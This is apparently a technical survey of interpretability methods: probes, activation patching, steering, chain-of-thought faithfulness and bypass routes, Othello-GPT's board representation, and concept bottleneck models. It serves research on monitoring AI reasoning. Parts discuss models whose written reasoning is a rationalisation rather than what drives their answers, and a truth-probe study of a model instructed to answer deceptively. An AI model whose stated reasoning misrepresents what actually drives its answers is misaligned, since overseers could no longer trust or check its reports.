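# Observing and Enforcing Internal Representations: When a Model Uses the Variables It States

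## Encoded, stated and used: definitions, tests and a small example

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns an input into an output. In a language model, each layer computes a list of activations for each token (a word or a fragment of one) and passes the list to the next layer. Unlike the network's weights, which are multipliers set during training, activations change from one input to the next. They often vary with things people can name, such as whether a sentence is true, how many objects a picture contains or how deeply a bracket sits inside other brackets, even though nobody assigns them a meaning. An internal variable is a nameable quantity that a model's activations carry.

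Researchers can either observe a model's internal variables or enforce them. To observe them, they study the trained model's activations without changing its training. To enforce a variable, they choose it in advance and use training or architecture to make the model carry it or state it. For instance, an agent that searches a building might have to name the room where it expects to find an object before it takes each step. This is useful because anyone can read what the agent expects. But training can teach the agent to name the right room without teaching it to walk there. The naming and the walking may come from separate computations, in which case the stated variable describes the agent's behaviour, often correctly, without affecting it.

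### Probes and interventions

The standard tool for observing a representation is the probe, a small classifier that predicts a variable from the model's activations. A researcher runs the model on many inputs, records the activations at one layer, labels each input with the true value of the variable and trains the probe to predict the label. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the activations. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe uses a small nonlinear network, which can detect more complicated patterns. If the probe does well on new inputs, the activations contain the variable in some form. The probe has no effect on how the model runs.

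In an intervention, the researcher lets the model process an input up to some layer, changes certain activations, lets the remaining layers run and compares the output with the original. Ablation removes part of the activations. For example, to remove a direction w of length one from a list of activations h, the researcher computes h − (h·w)w, which has no component along w. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations. An interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching, replaces activations with those the same model computes on a different input.

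Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both probes and activation copying on a twelve-layer image model. They trained it to count black squares and rectangles, one to ten per picture, until it made no mistakes. The model computes activations for each patch of the picture and for one extra summary token. Huang and Chang copied object A's activation from a picture of objects A and B into a picture of A alone. This should change nothing, since A is in both pictures. In the middle layers it changed the answer from 1 to 2, although probes on object patches at those layers recovered the count poorly. In the final layers, the probes on object patches passed 90% accuracy, but copying those patches no longer changed the answer. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the summary token's count is already fixed by then, so the model doesn't use the count information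 in the patches.

### Three properties

A model encodes a variable when a separately trained probe can recover its value from the activations. It states a variable when it outputs the value itself, as text or as a labelled unit. It uses a variable when changing the variable, with the input held fixed, changes the model's behaviour in the way we would expect from the variable's meaning.

That definition of use requires an edit to change the answer in a specific way. If somebody edits the count inside Huang and Chang's network from two to three, the network must then answer "three". An answer of "seven" would show only that the edit changed something the answer depends on.

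Philosophers make a similar distinction between encoded and used information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's 2023 criteria, which require that a pattern of activations bear information about a property and that the system use that information to perform its task. *Use and usability* (2026) makes the same point about brains, noting that information held in an easily decodable format in one area plays no role in the animal's behaviour if it never reaches other areas.

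Harding's third criterion is that the pattern must be able to misrepresent. *Representation in large language models* treats this criterion as unnecessary for testing whether something is a representation, but it is useful for stated variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the example of a network that compares pairs of faces, wrongly registers two expressions as the same, and therefore outputs the wrong label. A variable in use should produce this kind of intelligible error when it takes a false value, and an experimenter can supply the false value deliberately.

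### Where the statement can sit

Suppose a model receives a question, makes a statement and gives an answer. The statement may have no effect on the answer. In that case, the input affects an internal state, which separately affects the statement and the answer, so erasing the statement would leave the answer unchanged. The statement may still be accurate, because it may reflect the same state that drives the answer.

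At the opposite extreme, the input affects the answer only through the statement. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, write this condition as p(y | z, x) = p(y | x), where z is the question, x the written reasoning and y the answer. Once the reasoning is fixed, the question has no further effect on the answer.

In the intermediate case, information can reach the answer by two routes, one through the statement and one around it, called a bypass. A language model that writes a chain of thought (reasoning text before its answer) has both routes by default, because its answer can depend directly on the question as well as on the reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) measured both routes by adding hints to questions and estimating how much of each hint's influence passed through the reasoning. In several settings with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen-3-32B,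 the share through the reasoning was clearly above zero, and in some it exceeded the direct share. When the hint was in metadata, the direct share was usually larger.

Finally, the statement may be a rationalisation, where the model reaches an answer and then generates a reason that fits it. A reason written after the answer cannot have produced it, but even one written first may be a rationalisation, because the activations may already have fixed the answer.

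*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) sorts language models by a related scheme. A "causal chain" is the only-route case, and "full connection" is the case of two routes. In a "common cause" structure, the question affects both the reasoning and the answer, but neither affects the other. In "isolation", neither the reasoning nor the surrounding instruction affects the answer. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, identified the structures by intervention. They replaced the reasoning with random reasoning and, in a separate run, added to the instruction a false suggestion about the answer. On addition, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 0.998 to 0.994 with random reasoning, but to 0.826 with the false suggestion. On multiplication, random reasoning lowered accuracy from 0.816 to 0.040, while the false suggestion did not lower it. The same model can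 therefore rely on its written reasoning for one task and hardly use it for a similar one, so a result from one task may not hold for the model as a whole.

### An example with two weights

A toy network gives a numerical example of these arrangements. The input x is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One part of the network produces a report c, and another produces an answer y = a·x + b·c. Both c and y are trained to match x. The weight a is the strength of the bypass, which runs directly from x to y, and b is the strength of the route through the report.

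Suppose the report becomes perfect, so c always equals x. Then y = (a + b)x, and the average squared error of the answer is (a + b − 1)²/2. Every pair with a + b = 1 has zero loss. The networks (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) therefore give the same answers and reports on all ordinary data, although (1, 0) does not use its report and (0, 1) uses only its report. We can distinguish them by editing c by hand. If we keep x = 1 and change c from 1 to 0, the answer changes by b, which is 0, 0.5 and 1 for the three networks respectively.

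Further training of the report does not help, because its loss, for example (c − x)², does not contain b and so does not change it. The final value of b depends on the arbitrary starting point. The answer's error has the same slope in a as in b, so gradient descent (the usual training procedure, which adjusts each weight to reduce the error) changes both by equal amounts and preserves their difference. Starting from (0, 0), the network ends at (0.5, 0.5), and starting from (0.6, 0), it ends at (0.8, 0.2).

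Now suppose the report is wrong 10% of the time. A network with a + b = 1 misses by b whenever the report is wrong, so its average loss is 0.1·b². Only a = 1, b = 0 brings the loss to zero, so ordinary training on the task now discourages using the report. This is a general hazard of enforcement, because the report comes from the input and adds no information to it, so any noise in the report makes bypassing it more accurate.

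The experimenter forces the model to use c by adding swapped examples, in which c takes a value independent of x and the target equals c. The example x = 1, c = 0 has target 0, which requires a = 0, and x = 0, c = 1 has target 1, which requires b = 1. A later section covers interchange intervention training, which extends this idea to variables inside a network.

| Weights (a, b) | Answer at x = 1, c = 1 | Answer after setting c to 0 | Answer after cutting the route from x | Loss with 10% wrong reports | Loss on swapped examples |
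|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

A network forced to depend entirely on its report answers wrongly whenever the report is wrong, as the bottom row shows. It cannot make an exception for mistaken reports, because a mistaken report and a swapped one give it the same pair of values, x = 1 and c = 0. The correct answer to the task for that pair is 1, but swap training teaches the network to answer 0.

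### Decoding, with control tasks

The tests for use run from weak to strong, and decoding is the weakest. Even a claim that a model encodes a variable needs care, because a powerful probe may learn the variable by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they built a control task in which they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag in every sentence. These tags are unrelated to language, so a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

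An MLP probe scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0. The probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the MLP's score on the random tags shows how much it could have done by memorization. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

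Control tasks assume that success on random tags comes entirely from the probe and not from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its prompting-based method reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

A selective probe still doesn't show whether the model uses the variable. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations between broader and narrower concepts could be decoded in all four models it examined, but in Qwen3 14B the directions that carried them had only weak control over the words the model predicted. A failed probe also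 doesn't prove that the variable is absent, as the middle layers of Huang and Chang's counting model show.

Training for decodability does not help either. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small language models so that the activations over a written explanation would predict the verdict of an external checker. This made the activations informative but did not constrain the text. In a task about computer code, the coupling reached 98.6%, but the explanations were fluent prose about unrelated algorithms.

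### Agreement, and changing the stated value

The next two tests correspond to two kinds of faithfulness that Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) defined in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*. Correlational faithfulness is how closely behaviour agrees with the stated value when nobody intervenes. Causal faithfulness is how closely behaviour follows the stated value when somebody changes that value by hand. The behaviour should then fit the new value and no longer fit the old one.

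Comparing an agent's reports with its behaviour is useful because a mismatch reveals a problem. An agent that names the red room and walks to the blue one is either misreporting or ignoring its report. Agreement proves much less, and all three toy networks show full agreement. Roy and colleagues point out that an output which only reads the agent's memory can agree with behaviour but cannot be causally faithful, since no path leads from it to an action. Feeding the output back into the agent creates a path, but the agent still has no reason to use it, because the report repeats what is already in memory. The toy network with c = x has the same redundancy. This problem led them to train an agent to act on its own reports.

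Changing the stated value tests the path directly. A clear shift in the predicted direction establishes that the statement has influence, but not that it is the only influence. Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and scored dependence on the reasoning from 0 to 1. The score was 0.962 when they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning for a different answer, but 0.042 when they replaced it with a row of dots. The model went along with reasoning for a different answer, so the first edit alone would have made the reasoning seem decisive. But the model hardly needed any reasoning to reach its usual answer.

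A null result is ambiguous in a different way. Random reasoning had no effect on GPT-4's addition, which is consistent with the model never using its reasoning. It may also be that the model ignores text irrelevant to the sum but would follow a plausible wrong step.

### Changing the internal state

When a model's answer doesn't depend on its statement, editing the internal state can show whether the statement is an accurate report or an invention. Editing the statement can't show this, because the answer stays the same in either case. If changing one internal variable shifts both the statement and the behaviour in the direction the variable's meaning predicts, the two share a source.

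A common way to measure how much a model uses a variable is to delete the direction a probe has found and record the drop in performance. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this deletion often removes none of the information about the variable. Suppose the activations hold a variable y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deletion leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new probe can read y from the second copy without loss. The model's performance may collapse or stay the same, depending on which copy the model reads, but either way the model has not been tested without y.

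In Jiang's small networks, which tracked bracket depth and similar quantities, a refitted probe recovered its original accuracy in every case he checked. He then removed directions one at a time until no linear probe beat chance. Two pretrained models lost 0.71 and 0.89 of their relative accuracy this way, compared with less than 0.03 when he removed the same number of random directions. Most of their task performance therefore depended on representations that had appeared unused.

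A probe's direction can also mix features that the model uses with features it does not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe for the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the activations into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation pattern with a few active features. They then ranked the features in two ways, by closeness to the probe's direction and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top 100s shared 12 features. Deleting features that ranked high both ways flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on the number deleted. Deleting equally many features that ranked high only for closeness to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random sets of the same size flipped 1%.

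Even the features on both lists push the model's answer in one direction, which is not the same as representing what the model takes to be true. In one run of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 answers that flipped went from "True" to "False", and the model's accuracy did not rise.

The opposite worry with steering is that an edit may succeed too easily. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared steering vectors with the changes that occur when a model moves naturally from one answer to another. Their vectors were 77 times the size of the median natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times in a Llama model. Vectors this large can produce the target answer without recreating the state from which the model would normally compute it. At the natural size, steering had little effect. Patching has a milder form of the same problem.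 *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, in simple settings, swapping single coordinates between natural states will eventually produce combinations that the network never reaches by itself.

The place of the edit matters too. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) measure bypass by overwriting the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from a run that had no reasoning. They record how far the probability of the answer falls, then repeat the procedure at random other positions as a placebo. Their index is the difference between the two falls divided by their sum, with negative values set to zero, and the bypass is one minus the index. Qwen3-4B scored 0.0000 on the index. They warn against reading this as total neglect of the reasoning, because a model may take in the reasoning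 at an early layer and store the result at other positions before the layer where the edit is made. In Ananthula and Kumarappan's synthetic task, patching the explanation's activations at the first layer changed the model's claim in 73–89% of cases, against 31% for a model without the special training, while patching at the final layer changed none.

### Closing the bypass

A stronger test removes the alternative route to the answer. In the toy network, this means cutting the route from x. After the cut, (0, 1) gives the same outputs as before and (1, 0) always outputs 0. In a language model, the experimenter can block attention, which lets a token draw on earlier tokens. Wang and colleagues let the model read the question while it writes its reasoning, then stop the answer tokens from attending to the question.

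They combined the block with training on a counterpart of the swapped examples. Each example paired the original question with reasoning that a stronger model had written for a different answer, and used that answer as the target. Other training examples had a misleading question or no question. On ARC-Easy, the training alone raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on the dots test only from 0.042 to 0.078. The block alone raised it to 0.610, and both together raised it to 0.636. With both, accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 92.2% originally. Swapped examples appear to have had less effect here than in the toy network. A likely reason is that c always has a value in the toy network, whereas a language model can learn to follow reasoning when there is some and rely on the question when there is only a row of dots.

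Part of the gain from blocking is almost automatic, because a model without access to the question or any reasoning has little to base its answer on. A more informative test holds the reasoning fixed and swaps the question. In this test, the question's remaining influence fell from 0.358 to 0.002 with blocking, but on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, it rose from 0.382 to 0.480. The block on StrategyQA had to leave the proposition being judged visible, which may have let the model continue to bypass the reasoning.

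Blocking attention also leaves a subtler channel open, because the activations at the reasoning tokens were computed while the model could attend to the question. They can carry information about the question that the words do not express. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and count such information as part of the reasoning route, though a reader who sees only the words may not want to. When a labelled variable carries more information than its label describes, the excess is called leakage, which we discuss in the section on concept bottleneck models.

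### Unfamiliar inputs

All of these results apply only to the inputs tested. In a large network, the weight b is not a single number, because the answer may depend on the statement for one kind of question but not for another, as with GPT-4 on multiplication and addition. The strongest evidence therefore comes from repeating the interventions on data unlike the training data.

Many gains shrink when models are tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. Wang and colleagues tested three earlier methods for making reasoning faithful in this way. Their average combined scores were 0.310, 0.328 and 0.365, all below the 0.366 of models without this training. The method with the attention block averaged 0.650. Its advantage is plausible because a blocked connection stays blocked whatever the question is about, while a learned tendency to rely on the reasoning may not extend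 to new material.

When the architecture does not guarantee that a system's behaviour depends on the value it states, a user can test this by editing the value. Roy and colleagues note that the user can do so while the system runs, and so check whether its behaviour still follows the statement in the situation that looks unfamiliar.

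## Board positions in a game-playing model: a variable found by observation

Researchers can also use edits to test a variable that a model never states. The best-known example is the board position inside Othello-GPT, a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models). In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it only on lists of moves from the board game Othello.

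In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on colours across the board, and a single move can change many of them.

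The training data contained no board and no rules. Each of the 60 squares where a player can move was a word in the model's vocabulary, each game was a sequence of these words, and the model was trained to predict the next one. The main training set held 20 million games of random legal moves, so there was no strategy to learn. After training, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that the model had not memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

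### Reading the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always predicting "empty" gives an error rate of 47%. Linear probes had an error rate of 20.4% at best, not much lower than the 26.7% they reached on a network with random weights. MLP probes had an error rate of 1.7% at the seventh layer, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of the random network. The random network preserves some information about the moves, but the MLP probe could not recover the board accurately from it, so training must have made the board much easier to recover. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) separate the contributions of model and probe differently, by retraining the probe to recover states under altered rules.

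The linear probes failed because their labels described pieces as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the squares from the current player's point of view, as "mine", "yours" or "empty". Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% using the black and white labels. MLP probes using the black and white labels reached 98.7%.

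A linear probe can fail to read a disc's color even when the activations contain enough information to determine it. Let m be +1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc is black when m·t = 1. If the activations represent m and t along separate directions, a linear probe can read either one but not their product, because no weighted sum of m and t equals m·t. An MLP can compute the product. Someone choosing a variable for the model to state would probably have chosen black and white, and missed the simpler form in which the model already represented the board.

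The finding holds for more than one architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the board layout.

### Editing the board

To test whether the model uses the board, Li and colleagues took an unfinished game, picked one square and changed the activations at the last move until the MLP probe reported a different disc there. Each step of the edit was

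x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x,

where x is the list of activations, p(x) the probe's reading of it, B′ the desired board, L the probe's error relative to B′ and α the step size. This is the usual training update, except that it changes the activations and leaves all weights alone. A single edited layer was not enough, because later layers also draw on activations from before the edit. In one example the very next layer restored the original disc. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit at successive layers, and got the best results with five.

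They then compared the model's predictions with the rules. If N moves are legal on the edited board, the model's N most probable moves should be exactly those. Each legal move missing from the model's list and each illegal move on it counts as one error. Measured against the edited board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it, over 1,000 cases. In another 1,000 cases, which used boards that no legal game can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the model was not recalling similar games, since no game in the training data could have led to such a board.

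Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations. Changing a disc's colour this way left 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the edit, and removing a disc left 0.02, against 2.73. The predictions changed only when they edited enough layers.

These results meet the definition of use, because the predictions changed to the legal moves on the edited board while the list of moves stayed the same. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict moves, with no loss for the board. This avoids one of the problems with the two-weight network in the previous section, whose report could become perfect without affecting the answer. If training improved Othello-GPT's representation of the board, it was most likely because the board helped to predict moves.

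The model may also predict legal moves without using the whole board. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which probes read all 64 squares correctly and the earliest layer from which they could read off all the legal moves. From about the thirtieth move, the legal moves were sometimes readable at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so a rough rule based on empty squares may work nearly as well as the whole board. The model seems to bypass the board only partly, because edits to its board representation still worked in the second half of the game, with 0.112 errors against 1.988 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model either has several circuits for finding legal moves or makes a rough prediction in early layers and corrects it later using the board.

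### Variables that a model encodes and does not need

The argument from training pressure is only suggestive, because networks also carry information that their task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One training set contained only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of the resulting models with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a model trained on equally many ordinary pairs and 50% for chance.

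Control tasks, which catch probes that memorise words, would not have exposed this problem, because the probe's training and test sentences already used different verbs. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. With random starting vectors, a similar model's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 60.1%, which is still above chance. In a further experiment with artificial data, the models encoded a property that was pure noise with respect to the task.

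Architecture alone can also make a variable decodable. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on symbols generated by a process with four hidden states. A linear probe recovered well the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to each state given the symbols so far, but it did about equally well on untrained transformers. With Othello-GPT, probes recover the board clearly better from the trained model than from an untrained one.

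X also tested how the model's use of the state changed as he made the symbols less informative about it. He replaced an activation with one from another sequence, either in the same recovered state or in a different one, and compared the effects on the output. As the symbols became less informative, the extra change in output from using a different state fell from 0.227 to 0.002, while the share of variation that the probe explained fell only from 0.925 to 0.777. Part of the first drop is expected because less informative symbols also give the model less reason to change its prediction when the state changes.

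The direct way to find out whether a model needs a property is to remove it. Elazar and colleagues proposed this method in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), where they erased properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an earlier language model, and measured the effect on the words it predicted. The model did not necessarily use the properties that probes recovered easily. The method works only if the removal is complete and leaves everything else unchanged. In Jiang's networks with duplicate copies, the removal was incomplete.

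### Two tests of probe directions in language models

In their truth-probe study, Tiwari and colleagues found that a probe's direction can affect a model's answers even when the features closest to it have little effect. Removing the whole direction from the activations flipped 18.1% of the model's true-or-false answers. The 16 features most closely aligned with the direction accounted for only about a third of that effect. Sixteen features that were both aligned with the probe and influential on the answer accounted for two thirds, although removing them disturbed the activations less than half as much.

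One reason is that alignment doesn't measure how active a feature is. A feature adds its activation times its alignment to the probe's reading, so a well-aligned feature that is nearly always inactive adds almost nothing. Tiwari and colleagues also selected 16 features by this product, and removing them flipped 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction. The probe therefore contained useful information about what drove the model's answers, but its weights alone were not enough to find it. The study covers one model, and all the interventions were at one layer.

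*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), a larger study, got a more negative result. It examined six models from the Pythia family, with 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight training checkpoints each. In every model, a probe could read the target variable almost perfectly after 1,000 training steps. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and measured the change in the model's preference for the right answer, using random directions of the same length at the same place for comparison. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the probe's direction had no effect beyond the range expected from random ones. In four, all within the first 2,000 steps, it made the right answer less likely. It helped only in the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect had gone by step 16,000. With 48 comparisons and a cutoff of two standard deviations, about two would fall outside the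 range by chance.

This is good evidence against assuming that editing a readable direction will change behaviour, but much weaker evidence that the models did not use the variable. Xun tested one kind of edit, adding a vector along the probe's direction at one site. He varied the strength and found no response, so the edit was probably not just slightly too weak. But Othello-GPT, which certainly used its board representation, also tended to undo an edit made at a single layer. Xun says that the null results do not show that steering is impossible, and that edits to weights or trained interventions at several sites might work.

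The null results at the early checkpoints are less interesting than the later ones, because a variable cannot drive correct answers that the model does not yet give. At the start, the 12-billion-weight model's own scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones (0.524, where 0.5 is chance), and they passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint. By the later checkpoints, most of the larger models did fairly well at the task. Xun's replication on two OLMo-2 models gave results in the same direction, but they counted only as weak support under the rules he had fixed beforehand.

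### Why a good reading direction can be bad for writing

A probe may best separate two groups of activations by using numbers unrelated to the variable. Suppose a model has two activations, h₁ = y + n and h₂ = n, where y is the variable of interest and n is unrelated, such as sentence length. The best probe computes h₁ − h₂, which equals y exactly, so its direction is (1, −1). The negative weight on h₂ cancels the n in h₁, even though h₂ alone carries no information about y.

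Suppose that later layers recover y from h₁ − h₂ and n from h₂. Adding (1, 0) to the activations raises y by 1 and does not change n. Adding (1, −1) raises y by 2 but also lowers n by 1. Adding half of that vector gives the desired change in y but still lowers n by 0.5. The better writing direction is therefore (1, 0), the difference between the average activations for y = 1 and y = 0.

For many activations, a standard formula for the best reading direction is w = Σ⁻¹Δμ. Here Δμ is the difference between the two averages, and Σ (the covariance) describes how activations vary together among examples with the same value of the variable. If the activations vary equally in all directions, w and Δμ point the same way. Otherwise the two directions can differ a lot.

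Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two, given by (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction suited to reading, and as λ grows the direction approaches Δμ. They used three language models and two variables, truthfulness and sentiment. To compare the directions fairly, they set the strength of each edit to disturb the models' predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and variable, the best direction for steering was closer to Δμ than the best direction for probing.

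The average difference is not always the best direction for writing, however. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handles conflicting instructions, such as whether to answer in JSON or plain text. The average difference separated the cases best, but steering with it achieved a control score of only 0.156, compared with 0.530 for the mean of four probes, each trained on a different conflict. In both studies, the best direction for reading was not the best for writing, but the best direction for writing differed between them. For now, researchers have to try the edit to find out which direction works best. Nanda and colleagues' probe directions happened to work for both reading and writing.

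### Testing whether the model updates an edited value

An edit may produce the predicted answer by pushing the output towards it, without changing the variable. For a stricter test, Shih and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. At the token where the model had just written this bit, they changed the activations to represent the opposite value but left the written token unchanged.

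The rules then determine the correct next bit from the edited bit and the next move. Shih and colleagues looked at cases where the edited and original bits lead to different results. The model gave the result for the edited bit 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for similar edits in unrelated directions. When they kept the edited bit fixed and changed the next move, the model's answer usually changed as the rules require. An edit that only pushed the model towards a particular answer would have given the same answer for both moves.

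As a further check, the researchers gave the model activations copied from another sequence whose next bit conflicted with the one the current move required. The model produced the bit required by the current move in 80% of cases and the copied sequence's next bit in 20%. A second model, Mistral-7B, gave similar results.

An ordinary steering vector did nearly as well when judged only by the model's answers. In the first version of the task, it produced the desired next state 64% of the time, but at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the small set of directions where the model stored the bit. The vector therefore did not write the bit directly, but later layers might still have converted the rest into the right form, so this does not prove that it worked differently.

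Unlike the board in Othello-GPT, this variable came from enforcement. Training the model to write down every state gave it a variable that it used. But after the edit, the model followed the internal value instead of the written bit, so someone reading the written states would have predicted the wrong next step.

Othello-GPT has not been tested in the same way. Li and colleagues edited the board at the last move and looked at the next prediction, which shows that later layers use the edited board but not that the model carries the change forward through further moves. It may well not, because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, a transformer with eight layers cannot update a board one move at a time over a game of up to 60 moves. It has to compute the position afresh from the list of moves, which does not include the edit.

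### An encoded answer that the output does not give

Encoding and behaviour can also differ in the reverse way, when the activations contain the right answer but the model gives a wrong one. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, asked eight language models yes-or-no questions about imaginary worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe recovered at least 96.9% of the answers that fitted the imaginary world, while the models themselves answered correctly between 35% and 52.5% of the time.

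In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the direction for the answer eliminated 96% of the difference between the model's predictions for pairs of ordinary questions with opposite answers. But changing the value along that direction hardly affected the yes-or-no answers. Replacing the whole activation at that layer with one from a matched commonsense question corrected 57% of the wrong answers. The replacement activation may have contained the right answer, so this result does not explain why the model's own representation of the answer did not reach the output.

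## Concept bottleneck models: predictions routed through named concepts

A designer can make a network use named variables by letting its answer depend only on them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built image classifiers this way in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. One part of the network, g, predicts a list of labelled concepts, such as "bone spur" or "black wing", from an image x. A second part, f, called the head, computes the answer from these predictions alone, so the whole network is f(g(x)).

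Earlier versions of this idea were less accurate than networks that go straight from image to answer. Koh and colleagues showed how to convert almost any modern network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a loss that trains each unit to match its concept's label. Only the training images need concept labels.

### Three ways to train the model

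Let c be the true concept labels, y the true answer, L_C the error on the concepts and L_Y the error on the answer. Koh and colleagues compared three kinds of training, with each sum running over the training examples:

- Independent: g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c), and f separately minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y).
- Sequential: g learns as before, and then f minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint: g and f together minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c)].

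An independent head learns from true concept labels but receives predicted ones at test time. A sequential head learns from the predictions, including their mistakes. In joint training, the error on the answer also updates g, which pushes g to encode anything useful for the answer in the concept units. The weight λ sets how strongly the concept labels counteract this.

### Knee X-rays and birds

For the first test, Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays and ten concepts that radiologists grade, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The model had to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. Its root mean square error was 0.435 with independent training and 0.418 with sequential or joint training, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. The second test used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and 112 yes-or-no attributes. The bottleneck models were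 less accurate than the ordinary network on this test. The joint model misidentified 19.9% of the birds and the independent and sequential models about 24%, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

Enforcing the concepts made them easier to read accurately from the network. Linear probes on the ordinary network got about 9% of the bird attributes wrong, while the concept units got about 3% wrong. The bottleneck also helped when Koh and colleagues gave each species one type of background in training and a different one in testing. The ordinary network's error rose to 62.7%, while the joint model's rose to 48.2%.

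Koh and colleagues then simulated an expert correcting the model's concepts at test time by replacing the predicted concepts with the dataset's labels and running the head again. Correcting two knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, as expected, because its head had learned from true labels. But a joint model that gave the concepts little weight (λ = 0.01) got slightly worse.

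Corrections also helped with the birds, though it took several to make a large difference. That result somewhat overstates how much corrections help, because Koh and colleagues had given all birds of a species the same attributes. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* that a simple classifier given only the true attributes identified every species, so correcting all the attributes comes close to giving the model the answer.

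### A correct label can carry a second fact

In the toy network with two weights, the bottleneck sets the bypass strength, a, to zero. The image can then affect the answer only through the concept units, so the units are causal by construction. But use, as we defined it, also requires the answer to change in the way the concept's meaning predicts, and the architecture does not ensure this. The concept loss trains a unit to indicate whether a bone spur is present but does not prevent it from carrying other information about the image.

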